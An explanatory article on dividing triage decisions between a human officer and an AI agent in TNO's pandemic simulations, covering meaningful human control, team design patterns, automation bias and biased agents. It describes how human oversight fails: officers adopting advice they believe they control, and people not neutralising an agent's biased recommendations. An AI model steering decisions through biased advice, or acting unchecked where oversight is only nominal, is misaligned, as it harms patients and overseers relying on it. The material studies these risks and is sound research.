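# Sharing Triage Decisions Between a Human and an AI Agent in Simulated Mass-Casualty Events

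## Triage under scarcity and the ways to share the decision

Triage means sorting patients to decide who receives care first and what kind of care each gets. Medical staff do it at the scene of an accident and again when patients arrive at the emergency department. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, the general goal is to give effective care in order of priority while making good use of time and resources.

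On an ordinary day, the sickest patients are treated first. The 2025 review *Enhancing global disaster preparedness* defines a mass-casualty incident as one that overwhelms local services, whereas they can manage a multiple-casualty incident, such as a typical road accident. Earthquakes, attacks and pandemics can all cause mass-casualty incidents. According to the 2022 scoping review *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, once demand exceeds capacity, priority shifts from the most severe casualties to the people most likely to benefit from the care available. The aim becomes the best care for the largest number of people. A man whose injuries would normally be treated first may be treated last, because the surgical team that might save him in four hours could save several others in the same time.

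The triage officer, a physician, nurse or medic, makes these choices. Since 2020 researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, have studied what happens when the officer shares the work with an agent, meaning software that advises on triage decisions or makes them. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, later took up a related question in its In the Moment programme. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations with few participants. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) treats the results of its own pandemic simulation as an indication of what to expect and warns against drawing final conclusions from them about real medical use.

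### Sorting casualties and allocating beds

Triage refers to two rather different jobs. One is sorting casualties in the field, and the most common scheme for this in the United States is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment). The fire department of Newport Beach, California, and the town's Hoag Hospital developed it in 1983, according to the archived background notes to the *START Adult Triage Algorithm*. A responder should need less than a minute per casualty. The steps below combine the checks and tag colours in that algorithm, published by the US health department (HHS), with the decision rules that *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale* applied to the hospital records of earthquake victims.

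1. A casualty who can walk gets a green tag (minor).
2. A casualty who does not breathe spontaneously gets a black tag (expectant). Expectant patients are unlikely to survive; they should still receive pain relief and palliative care.
3. For everyone else the responder checks breathing rate, circulation and mental state. A casualty who takes fewer than 30 breaths a minute, has adequate circulation and obeys simple commands gets a yellow tag (delayed): the injuries may be serious, but the patient should hold out for several hours.
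4. A casualty who fails any of those three checks gets a red tag (immediate) and needs attention within minutes, an hour at the outside.

Responders judge circulation by the pulse at the wrist or by how fast blood returns to a pressed fingertip. The earthquake study was based on records and instead used a systolic blood pressure above 80 mmHg.

Under START, a responder tags each casualty based almost entirely on that person's condition, so ten earlier red tags do not affect whether an eleventh casualty gets one. The black tag is a partial exception, because HHS's definition includes the level of available care as well as the severity of the injuries. If eleven people have red tags and only one ambulance is waiting, the tags do not determine who goes in it.

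The other job, which TNO simulated, is allocating hospital beds. The officer sends each arriving patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, and the hospital has fewer beds than the patients need. The Dutch use "code black" for the declared state in which hospitals can no longer give every patient normal care. Under code black, giving a patient a bed means denying it to someone else, who may not have arrived yet. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe two risks: an officer who keeps a severely ill patient out of intensive care may be unjustly withholding essential care, and one who admits a moderately ill patient may have to turn away a severely ill one an hour later. The officer therefore can't decide by examining the patient alone, because the right decision also depends on how many beds are left and on a guess about who is still to come.

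### Two patients and one bed

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, use a small example. Two patients need intensive care and one bed is free. Suppose also that the two are medically equal: the same symptoms, the same fitness, the same chance of pulling through. Medicine then gives the officer no reason to prefer either of them, and the officer still has to choose. One patient might be thirty years younger. One might be a nurse who caught the virus at work, or have small children. The officer could ignore all of that and draw lots, or give the bed to whoever came in first, and these too are views about what people owe each other, however neutral they look.

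The officer cannot avoid the moral problem by delaying the decision either. Van der Waa and colleagues treat speed as a moral matter in its own right, because patients receive no care while they wait, and their condition worsens.

Guidelines settle some of these cases in advance. The official Dutch guidelines for crisis conditions, which Van den Bosch and colleagues simplified for their experiment, include non-medical considerations. For example, a health worker who became infected on duty has priority over an otherwise similar patient in another profession. But rules can conflict. If one rule favours younger patients and another favours fitter ones, they don't settle the choice between a fit old man and an unfit young one. Van den Bosch and colleagues expect the officer to rely on personal moral values in such cases, and each further factor makes the choice harder.

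Other triage decisions are easy. If a patient is severely ill and beds are empty, any competent colleague would make the same choice. The TNO papers call a decision "morally salient" when it requires considering values or ethical guidelines, and much of the design work that follows depends on whether software can distinguish the two kinds.

### Who answers for the choice

Suppose an agent gives the bed to one of the two patients and the other dies. The family may want an explanation, the hospital may want to discipline someone, and a court may have to decide who is liable. None of them can hold a piece of software to account. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that artificial agents have no legal position. They conclude that humans must be accountable when an agent's actions break the rules, and that humans therefore need control over the agent.

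Writing a doctor's name on the form is not enough to give a human control of a triage decision, and the literature on meaningful human control largely tries to explain why. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody could fairly take the blame. One early response was to keep a human "in the loop". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) explains that this fell short because a person supervising a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities may be unable to do anything useful. An operator in the loop also has almost no control if the whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on, an example mentioned in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

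Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replaced the loop with two conditions, both of them necessary.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the result. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have acted differently to match. They adapted this counterfactual test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Good results alone are not enough to pass it. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until someone noticed that it was detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs. A triage agent would fail in the same way if it picked the sickest patients only because the sickest patients in its training data had tended to arrive at night.

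**Tracing** requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any bad intent, when programmers know the system's limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they are answerable but overrate the system. The same gap can arise between a software supplier and a hospital physician.

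The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be those of the operator, designers, legislators or policy-makers, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this in particular cases. In triage, an officer may favour parents of young children while a national guideline gives family no weight. When the two would put different patients first, an agent cannot follow both. Control also does not guarantee a good decision. A system that faithfully carries out a bad instruction is still under control in this sense, and the person who gave the instruction is to blame.

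Tracing also allows a person to exercise control in advance. A drunk driver who cannot steer at the moment of the crash is still responsible, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a person could control an agent through earlier actions, though it is debatable whether prior instruction is enough for a triage officer. A NATO research group, cited by van der Waa and colleagues, put more weight on time, requiring that humans be able to make informed choices soon enough to influence the system and bring about or prevent an effect. An officer with full authority could still fail that test if too many patients were waiting. Because the demands vary so much with the setting, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) does not treat meaningful human control as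 something a system either has or lacks.

### Team design patterns and the four arrangements

If control depends on who does what, and when, designers need a way to write that down. A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and software divide a task, who watches whom, and who may step in. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen et al., 2020) first applied this existing idea to moral decisions, treating a moral decision as work that a team can divide. One member may notice that a situation is morally sensitive, another may make the decision, and someone may have to explain the background first. The paper also names the job of "value elicitation", which means making a person's moral values explicit and transferring them to an agent.

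Their patterns are drawings with notes. Human and machine figures lift blocks, red for moral work and blue for the rest, and a list of requirements, advantages and disadvantages goes with each drawing. The examples in 2020 were surgical robots and surveillance drones. Four patterns ran from a human who makes every moral decision to an agent that makes them all, and the notes are frank about what could go wrong. The human who has to supervise everything may miss the moment to intervene and become an "ethical scapegoat". An agent's explanation may bias the person it should help. For the fully autonomous pattern the authors thought effective implementation impossible with the technology of the time. (TNO built a version for triage within a year all the same, using simple rules and a handful of patient characteristics.)

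For the triage work, van der Waa and colleagues reworked these ideas into three patterns and renumbered them, so TDP-1 in the 2021 paper is a different pattern from TDP-1 in the 2020 paper. The baseline, in which the officer works alone, is a fourth arrangement. The table uses the 2021 numbering.

| Arrangement | Who sees the patient | Who decides | Who can overrule | When the human's influence comes in |
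|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only (baseline) | The officer | The officer, for every patient | Nobody | At each patient |
| Advice (TDP-1, "data-driven decision support") | The officer and the agent | The officer, for every patient | The officer can reject any advice | At each patient |
| Divided (TDP-2, "dynamic task allocation") | The officer and the agent | The agent for some patients, the officer for the others | The officer, by changing the division | Beforehand, through value elicitation, and during the work |
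| Pre-instructed (TDP-3, "supervised autonomy") | The agent, while the officer watches | The agent, for every patient | Nobody during the work | Beforehand, and again before the next round |

The sources disagree about who divides the patients, which the divided row doesn't show. In the 2021 design, the agent proposes the division. It keeps the routine patients and passes the morally salient ones to the officer, who can change the allocation at any time. According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the human assigns some patients to the agent. Correcting the agent's division is less work for the officer than making one, but it also makes mistakes easier to miss.

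What the agent needs to know differs in each case. An agent that only gives advice needs no explicit model of moral values, because it never decides; in the 2021 design, it learns from other people's decisions. An agent that divides the patients must recognise a moral decision, which van der Waa and colleagues think takes a less sophisticated model than resolving one. It can detect that two people need the last bed without being able to judge who should get it. If it fails to detect this, it will make a choice that nobody designed it to make. The pre-instructed agent has to resolve such cases by itself, so its decisions depend on how well the elicited values fit the patients who arrive. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that when the instructions give no clear answer, the agent will have to improvise and may depart from what the officer would have wanted.

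Handing decisions to the agent saves the officer time. An agent that only advises leaves every decision, and so most of the workload, with the officer, who must also read the advice. Dividing the patients should free the officer for the hard cases, provided that checking the division does not take up the time saved. A pre-instructed agent can decide almost at once, so no patient gets worse waiting for its decision. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this pattern most useful where humans are too slow or communication is unreliable, as in missile defence and underground search and rescue. Human decisions can also become too slow in an emergency unit when enough patients arrive.

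## The simulated emergency unit and the human who decides alone

TNO's researchers tried all four arrangements in the same software, which simulated a hospital emergency unit during a pandemic. Health professionals used it in November 2020, and 21 people without medical training used it in February 2021. Both studies began with the human-only arrangement, in which the officer decides using only the patients' details, the number of free beds and a set of guidelines.

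### Sixteen patients and nine beds

Each round has sixteen fictitious patients. In the version that Van den Bosch and colleagues describe, the hospital has three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and a general practitioner can treat any number of patients at home. If no bed comes free during the round, at least seven of the sixteen have to go home, however ill they are. The designers also made intensive care run short by sending in more severely ill patients than it can hold. Van der Waa and colleagues also fixed the order of arrival to create moral dilemmas, and checked in pilot sessions that the dilemmas arose.

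Patients arrive at irregular intervals. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told participants to expect roughly 12 to 20 patients but didn't tell them the exact number, so an officer who had seen twelve couldn't know whether another was coming.

The left side of the screen shows the waiting patients, and the right side shows the hospital from above. When opened, a patient's card shows a photograph of a computer-generated face and a short story with some medical history. A coloured dot shows whether the symptoms are mild (green), average (orange) or severe (red). The card also lists the patient's age, gender, marital status, profession and fitness. Fitness matters because an unfit patient may not survive intensive treatment. Van den Bosch and colleagues added the stories to make the dilemmas easier to feel, and kept the details plausible by avoiding combinations such as an eighteen-year-old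 with four children.

A health model then determines how each patient's condition changes. Van der Waa and colleagues describe it as a relatively simple linear function of symptom severity, fitness and assigned care, which means that each factor improves or worsens the condition in proportion to its size. The severity shown on the screen changes with the patient's condition until the patient recovers or dies. Patients who are still waiting get no care and deteriorate. The researchers sped up both decline and recovery so that officers would see consequences within the session. For the 2021 experiment, the model also calculated which patients were still alive one simulated day after triage and how healthy they were.

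Van den Bosch and colleagues claim no medical validity for this model. They wanted it to give participants plausible feedback and to score every round by the same measure, and it does both. But a death in the simulation means only that a patient did badly under the formula. If the formula overstates how much intensive care helps very unfit patients, for example, a way of working that sends them there will appear to save more lives than it would in a hospital.

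### The code-black protocol

The officer also works from written guidelines, which the researchers simplified from a real Dutch protocol. That protocol, Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG's *Draaiboek Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname* (2020), sets out how to choose between intensive-care patients on non-medical grounds. Van Benthem and Sie (2021) told the Dutch parliament in their briefing *Draaiboek 'Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname'* that patient numbers in the province of Brabant rose very fast in March 2020, nobody knew how they would develop, and local triage documents began to appear. The health inspectorate asked the two doctors' organisations to draw up national rules instead.

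The protocol uses the term "phase 3" instead of "code black", because Dutch emergency planners already used "code black" for a crisis that needs coordination between regions, which can happen while intensive care still has room. It divides phase 3 into steps. In step A, nearly all intensive-care beds are full, and doctors exclude some patients on medical criteria. In step B, they tighten those criteria. Step C begins when there are still too few beds and no further medical reason to prefer one remaining patient to another. In the protocol's example, ten patients need one bed. Medical criteria exclude six, and the choice among the other four depends on non-medical considerations.

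Step C applies these considerations in a fixed order:

1. Patients who will probably need a shorter stay in intensive care go first, because their beds come free sooner and more people can be treated.
2. Next come certain care workers.
3. Next come patients from a younger generation. The generations run from 0 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80, and 80 upwards.
4. If patients are still level, chance decides: first come, first served if they arrived one after another, and a lottery if they arrived together.

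The care-worker rule is narrower than its summary in the TNO work, which mentions only infection on duty. Under the protocol, the worker must have had frequent and risky contact with different patients, and must have worked in a sector short of protective equipment, regionally or nationally. The rule is justified on the grounds that these workers ran a risk beyond the normal one because society had failed to protect them. It is not based on hospitals needing their staff back, since people who leave intensive care face a long rehabilitation. In the revised version of November 2020, Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG expected that the rule would not apply at all if stocks of equipment held up. Bollen, van Mook and ten Hoopen still raised legal, ethical and practical reservations about it in *Voorrang voor zorgmedewerkers bij covid-19-triage*.

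Age priority rests on the "fair innings" argument that everyone should have, as far as possible, an equal chance to pass through the stages of life, and older people have already had more of that chance. In the protocol's thought experiment, people who did not know which generation they belonged to would care more about reaching a normal lifespan than about slightly improving their odds of exceeding one. The protocol's response to the charge of age discrimination is that everyone passes through different ages, which is not true of sex or ethnicity. According to the protocol, the boundaries are uncomfortable because a patient of 59 goes before one of 61, but any other set of age groups would have boundaries too.

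The protocol also lists factors that must never count, including sex, social position, disability, personal relationships and ability to pay. Yet the TNO patient card shows gender and marital status, so an officer who favours a married father over a single woman is using information that the real protocol forbids. This mismatch matters more once officers can pass such preferences to an agent.

The simulation departs from the protocol in two more ways. In the protocol, the non-medical considerations apply only to intensive care, and a hospital whose wards are full has to look for a bed elsewhere. The simulated hospital has only six ward beds, and there are no other hospitals to take its patients. The protocol also assigns the choice to a multidisciplinary team, but in the simulation one person makes it.

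These questions were politically contested at the time. In January 2021, Jetten (2021), in *Motie van het lid Jetten c.s*, asked the government to reconsider its position on the protocol. The second TNO experiment took place a month later, during the public debate. Van den Bosch and colleagues assumed that the debate would help participants take the task seriously. Dutch hospitals never had to use the rules.

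### A round without an agent

The officer's first instruction is to put the whole group of patients before the patient at hand. In the 2021 experiment, participants learned this from a video, practised with the controls, and kept a printed copy of the guidelines beside them.

1. Patients appear in the waiting area. The officer may open their cards in any order.
2. The officer reads the card, compares it with the guidelines and checks which beds are free.
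3. The officer sends the patient to intensive care, to the ward or home. Where the guidelines give no clear answer, the officer follows personal judgement.
4. The health model updates the patients. Those still waiting get worse, new ones come in, and the officer picks the next card.

Choosing whom to look at first is already a triage decision. The dots help because an officer can go straight to the red ones, but the officer still has to read two red patients one after the other, and the second may die while the officer is reading the first.

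Triage researchers usually distinguish under-triage, giving a patient too low a priority, from over-triage, giving one too high a priority. In the field, both often begin with a misreading, such as a missed sign of poor circulation. The simulation mostly removes that cause because the dot shows the officer how severe the symptoms are, but the officer still faces the difficulty of allocating beds. The human-only round is therefore a baseline for how people distribute scarce care when they already know how ill everyone is, and it can't show how often an unaided medic would misjudge a casualty. Participants in the 2021 experiment followed the guidelines least often when working alone, but the experiment's score does not separate under-triage from over-triage.

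### Holding back a bed

Assigning an intensive-care bed is nearly irreversible under the Dutch protocol. Doctors may stop treating a patient whose prospect of recovery is no longer sufficient, and they may apply that test more strictly as scarcity grows. They may not stop treatment because someone with a stronger claim to the bed has arrived. Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG argue that if doctors could do this, any patient's treatment could end at any moment for reasons unrelated to that patient.

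The table follows five invented patients through the simulated hospital, assuming that patients stay where the officer sends them. The guidelines prescribe intensive care for a severely ill patient who is reasonably fit. One officer applies this rule to each patient in turn, while the other holds a bed back when the fourth patient arrives.

| Arrival | Patient | Officer who takes each patient in turn | Intensive-care beds left | Officer who holds a bed back | Intensive-care beds left |
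|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe, average fitness | Intensive care | 2 | Intensive care | 2 |
| 2 | Moderate, average fitness | Ward | 2 | Ward | 2 |
| 3 | Severe, average fitness | Intensive care | 1 | Intensive care | 1 |
| 4 | Severe, very fit | Intensive care | 0 | Ward | 1 |
| 5 | Severe, average fitness | Ward | 0 | Intensive care | 0 |

The second officer is betting that the fourth patient is strong enough to pull through on the ward and that someone who is not will turn up later. Some made-up numbers show when the bet is a good one. Say the fit patient has a 95% chance of surviving in intensive care and 85% on the ward, while the weaker patient has 60% in intensive care and 20% on the ward. Let p be the probability that the weaker patient arrives. The expected number of survivors among the two is then:

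- if the fit patient gets the bed: 0.95 + 0.20p
- if the officer holds it back: 0.85 + 0.60p

Holding the bed back loses 0.10 of a life whatever p is and gains 0.40p, so it is the better choice when p is above one quarter. The choice depends on how much the bed adds to each patient's chances, and the revised Dutch protocol describes its medical criteria in similar terms, as the "incremental probability of survival". Early in a round, with a dozen patients still to come, p is probably high, but it is low near the end, when the same fit patient should have the bed. Two officers at different points in a round could therefore both be right to treat identical patients differently.

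An officer working alone has to guess all of these figures. If the officer guesses wrong and no weaker patient appears, the fit patient has received less care without helping anyone else, an intensive-care bed stands empty, and one of the six ward beds has gone to someone who didn't need to be there.

According to Van den Bosch and colleagues, many participants discovered this strategy and achieved better compliance for the group as a whole by relaxing the rules for individuals. The table gives some reason to doubt that compliance improved. Each officer departs from the guidelines once, the first with the fifth patient and the second with the fourth, so holding back changes who is likely to live without improving the tally. The tally could improve if beds came free during the round, or if the guidelines allowed more than one destination for some patients. The researchers acknowledge as a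 limitation that the design cannot show whether participants really used the strategy or whether it worked. The expert who judged compliance assessed every patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left.

The real protocol accounts for future patients differently. In its revised version, the triage team compares patients who need a bed at the same time, which in practice means those who arrive before the team has decided and the bed is ready. A specialist must already have established that each of them needs intensive care, so a patient who has not yet arrived cannot be compared. Planning ahead happens at national level. Phase 3 starts when more than 80% of intensive-care places are occupied after all possible expansion, and from then on doctors apply stricter medical criteria to everybody. A fit patient might still miss out on a bed under this system, but because of a published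 threshold rather than one tired physician's hunch about the next hour.

### Seven professionals in November 2020

Van der Waa and colleagues first wanted to know whether health care workers would find this believable. They recruited seven through their own networks. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. (The paper's introduction calls the participants ambulance nurses, which does not match this description.) Each spent about two hours alone with one interviewer.

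All seven were to work through the arrangements in the same order: human-only, advice, divided and pre-instructed, with sixteen new patients each time. One of them missed the divided round because of a technical fault. Their instructions were to apply the guidelines and, in the rounds with an agent, to fall back on their own moral values whenever the guidelines seemed inconclusive or inappropriate. From the second round on they thought aloud, and the interviewer prompted them to explain their reasons as well as their actions. After each round with an agent they filled in short questionnaires, which covered such things as whether they had felt responsible for the patients' well-being and had kept an overview of the beds. The researchers had found no validated questionnaire for control over an agent, so they wrote their own and used the answers mainly to start a conversation.

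The professionals answered questions about realism directly after the human-only round. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 75.71 for how well the simulated triage matched their own understanding of it, and 76.43 for how well the stressors, such as time pressure and scarce beds, matched what they would expect in reality. Two of them found the pace of arrivals too high. Van der Waa and colleagues took the scores as reassurance that the simulation was suitable for studying human control. That seems fair up to a point, but the averages come from only seven people, recruited through personal contacts. The second question also asked about expectations, and no Dutch hospital had been through code black. The scores show that informed people found the task plausible, but they don't validate the health model, which nobody had asked the professionals to check.

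The study was qualitative, and its value lies in what the professionals said about working with each agent. It does not report how many patients survived or how often the professionals followed the guidelines. The fixed order of the rounds makes their comments harder to interpret, because everyone worked with the advising agent after one round of practice and with the pre-instructed agent last, after an hour or more of difficult choices. If they liked the last arrangement least, fatigue and the habit of deciding for themselves may have contributed. Van den Bosch and colleagues later randomised the order of the three agent rounds, but the human-only round still came first.

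## The agent advises and the human decides

In their second round, the seven professionals could consult an agent. Van der Waa and colleagues showed its advice alongside each patient's details and estimated chances of surviving in intensive care, on the ward and at home. One professional called this a sensible split, in which the agent did the quick calculations and the human made the moral decision. The case for this arrangement also depends on the assumption that a human with the last word will catch the agent's mistakes.

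### Ten lay people behind the advice

The design called for an agent that learns from other doctors' decisions, which would in effect let an officer consult many colleagues. The agent that the professionals used was based instead on the choices of ten people without medical expertise. Van der Waa and colleagues asked them to assign care to each of sixteen patients, with no limit on beds, and to rate how much each characteristic, such as age or severity of symptoms, had counted in their choice. For each patient, the researchers ranked the three kinds of care by how many people had chosen them. The agent recommended the most popular kind that was still available.

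Suppose seven of the ten sent a patient to intensive care, two chose the ward and one chose home. The agent would recommend intensive care while a bed was free there. Once all three beds were occupied, it would recommend the ward, and once the ward was full, it would recommend home.

An agent built this way takes no account of scarcity until the beds run out. The ten raters voted on what they thought each patient needed and never had to choose whom to turn away. If they favoured intensive care for every severely ill patient, the agent would never hold a bed back. An officer who always followed its advice would give out intensive-care beds largely in order of arrival, which the Dutch protocol allows only as a last resort.

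The agent's advice was the majority view of ten lay people, but the professionals generally thought it represented what doctors decide. One remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

### Three kinds of explanation

Explanations should help an officer decide when to trust advice. Van der Waa and colleagues used three kinds.

A **confidence explanation** shows how certain the agent is that its advice is right, and preferably why. The agent could support its certainty with a review of similar past cases, but an officer with a full waiting room has no time to read one. A shorter version gives only a count, for example that the advice was right for 17 of 20 earlier patients with severe symptoms and average fitness. In triage, someone must judge which of those earlier decisions were right before the agent can give this count.

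A **feature attribution** lists the characteristics that most influenced the recommendation, which can include some that weighed against it. TNO's version showed the five characteristics that the raters had mentioned most often for the care in question. If marital status appeared on the list, an officer who knew that the guidelines forbid its use would have grounds to distrust the advice. But the list does not explain why a characteristic mattered. Van der Waa and colleagues also warn that people interpret such lists differently and that the lists may lead them to trust a system too much.

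TNO's list was also weak as an explanation, because the agent only counted votes and never weighed anyone's age or fitness. The list therefore showed what ten people believed had influenced them. Van der Waa and colleagues themselves required explanations to reflect the agent's reasoning accurately, but this agent did very little reasoning.

A **contrastive explanation** gives the reason for choosing one option over another. It is usually hard for software to produce because a person who asks "why the ward?" may mean "why not intensive care?" or "why not home?". When the agent advises and the officer chooses a different option, that choice shows which comparison to explain. If the agent recommended the ward and the officer is about to send the patient home, the software can explain why it ranked the ward above home, perhaps by pointing to poor fitness that the officer had overlooked. This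 is probably the most useful moment for an explanation, though it gives the officer more to read just when they were ready to move on.

The professionals felt under extreme time pressure and hardly used any of the explanations. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read" and suggested a visual form instead. Another trusted the agent because he took it to represent other doctors, so he felt able to ignore the explanations altogether, although they were supposed to test that trust.

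After the round, the professionals rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.38 out of 5 on average. This is weak evidence in the explanations' favour, since the professionals also said that the conditions had not let them judge the explanations properly. They liked the survival estimates more. Five of them missed the estimates in the next round, when the agent no longer gave them, and had regarded them as an explanation of the agent's reasoning, although the researchers had not presented them as one. The professionals apparently found a number they could read at a glance more useful than a paragraph that took as long to read as another patient's card.

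Making people read the explanation may not solve the problem either. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts. The physicians then received an estimate from one of two AI systems, only one of which provided explanations. They moved their estimates towards the advice by a median of four points, with no significant difference between explained and unexplained advice. With 32 physicians, the study could have missed a modest effect of the explanations.

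### What the professionals did with the advice

The professionals found the round difficult and strenuous. All seven felt responsible for the patients, with four choosing the highest point on the five-point scale and three the next highest. They worried that patients would get worse while waiting, but most said they could cope with the pressure and that the survival estimates helped. Overall, they reported having adequate control. All judged that their decisions had followed both the guidelines and their own moral values.

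Their account of how they used the advice makes that sense of control harder to interpret. They took the agent's agreement with their first opinion as confirmation, and many took its disagreement as a sign that they should change their decision.

An officer who switches to the agent's recommendation whenever the two disagree has no effect on the outcome, because every patient gets what the agent recommended. That officer has still read every card, formed an opinion and pressed every button, and may sincerely report having been in control. The professionals probably did not yield every time, but the study has no count of how often they did, and the questionnaire answers don't show whether an officer weighed the advice or merely adopted it.

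The paper counts their preferences in several ways, and the counts do not agree:

- Three of the seven preferred the advice arrangement to the other two, and two more named a combination of advice and divided patients as their ideal.
- In the comparison of all the arrangements, all seven reported advice as their preferred design.
- Five put it first when they ranked the three.
- Three favoured it for the sense of control it gave them.

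Different questions may explain some of these differences, but three out of seven and seven out of seven can't both be correct answers to the same question. The paper also mentions a professional who favoured the pre-instructed agent, provided the officer could overrule it. In every count, though, more professionals liked advice best than any other arrangement. They liked it mainly because they made every decision themselves, although they felt the agent supported them rather than worked with them.

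### Automation bias

Van der Waa and colleagues noticed that some professionals relied on the agent's judgement more than their own, despite instructions to be critical, and suspected automation bias. This is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. The formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, takes from aviation and healthcare research, describes people using a machine's cues as a substitute for looking carefully themselves. Two kinds of error result:

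- In an **omission error**, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An officer might overlook a serious illness in a patient's history because nothing in the advice drew attention to it.
- In a **commission error**, the person follows a wrong instruction. An officer might send a severely ill patient home because the agent recommended it, with an empty bed on the ward and a red dot on the card.

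A more charitable explanation is that the professionals reconsidered intensive care because they believed many experienced doctors would choose the ward, which is a good reason to reconsider. If so, they were mistaken about where the advice came from, and an honest label on the advice might correct that.

Experiments disagree on whether people defer to machines in particular. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI system or from a colleague. Those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with the advice. The participants in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) followed recommendations from algorithms more closely than almost identical ones from people, although the researchers had told them the two were equally accurate. They also felt more confident in their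 answers when they could adjust the recommendation, whatever its source. The remedy may depend on whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general, because training physicians to be wary of computers would not help those who are too easily persuaded by anybody.

### Can the officer correct a biased agent?

In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, TNO researchers Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would neutralise an agent's biased advice during pandemic triage. A human and an agent triaged patients together, with the agent providing advice and extra information. The advice was sound in one condition and biased in the other. The data suggest that people may not have enough control to neutralise the bias. The researchers call the study exploratory, and it supports a warning better than it supports an estimate of how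 often people fail.

Van der Stigchel's master's thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), describes what appears to be the same experiment and concludes more firmly that participants were not resilient to the agent's bias. The agent gave no explanations. An explanation might have exposed the bias, but only if participants had read it, and the professionals in the other TNO study mostly did not read the explanations.

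Bias is harder to catch than a random mistake because each biased recommendation may look reasonable by itself. Suppose an agent gives wrong advice for 10% of patients, all of them over seventy, and that people over seventy make up a fifth of arrivals. Half of the patients over seventy then get wrong advice. But in a round of sixteen patients, an officer would meet only about three people over seventy and see one or two bad recommendations, for patients who also differ in fitness, symptoms and profession. To recognise the pattern, the officer would have to remember earlier cards while new patients were arriving. A hospital that compared several hundred recommendations by age would see it at once.

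The effect may also continue after the advice stops. In an experiment by Vicente (2025), people classified tissue samples, some of them with help from an AI system that was systematically wrong about certain cases. The assisted group made more errors on those cases than an unassisted control group, and kept doing so after the help stopped. If triage officers learn in the same way, withdrawing a biased agent would not immediately remove its influence.

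### When the last word improves the decision

How much good does the last word do? A little arithmetic separates the cases. Let a be the share of patients for whom the agent's advice is right. Let w be the probability that the officer wrongly rejects right advice, and r the probability that the officer replaces wrong advice with the right decision. The officer and the agent together are then right for this share of patients:

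a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

Suppose the agent is right for a fraction a of patients, and the officer rejects a fraction w of its good advice and corrects a fraction r of its mistakes. The fraction of correct decisions is then a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r. For an officer who always follows the advice, w and r are both zero and the result is a. An officer who sometimes overrules the agent does better than this only if (1 − a)r is greater than aw, meaning that they correct more decisions than they spoil. The condition is harder to meet when the agent is more accurate. If the agent is right for 90% of patients, an officer who rejects just 5% of its good advice must correct more than 45% of its mistakes to improve on the agent alone.

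The best figures come from radiology. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining forty, twelve were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating when the suggestion was correct and when it was wrong. The last column uses the formula above to combine the two rates for forty mammograms with twelve wrong suggestions.

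| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right 70% of the time. On these figures, only the very experienced readers did better, by about one percentage point, than they would have by copying every suggestion. The others rejected too many correct suggestions and accepted too many wrong ones.

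An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and reading a mammogram is a different job from allocating a bed, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to an emergency unit. But they contradict the general claim that a qualified human who makes the final decision will correct the machine's mistakes. The professionals in the TNO study had less time per patient than a radiologist normally has, and their reason for trusting the advice was false.

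Advice can still help. An officer who would otherwise do worse than the agent gains by following its advice, even though some of it is wrong. In TNO's later experiment, participants complied with the guidelines more often and more patients survived with advice than without it. That experiment compared advised humans with unaided ones, whereas the formula compares the human-agent pair with the agent alone. Advice can therefore improve an officer's results even if the officer adds nothing to what the agent would achieve alone.

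### Making wrong advice easier to reject

Changing the form of the advice can reduce a biased model's influence on people's decisions. In *Just Following AI Orders*, participants chose whether to call for medical help or the police in mental-health emergencies. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of model only flagged a description of the case, without recommending an action, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

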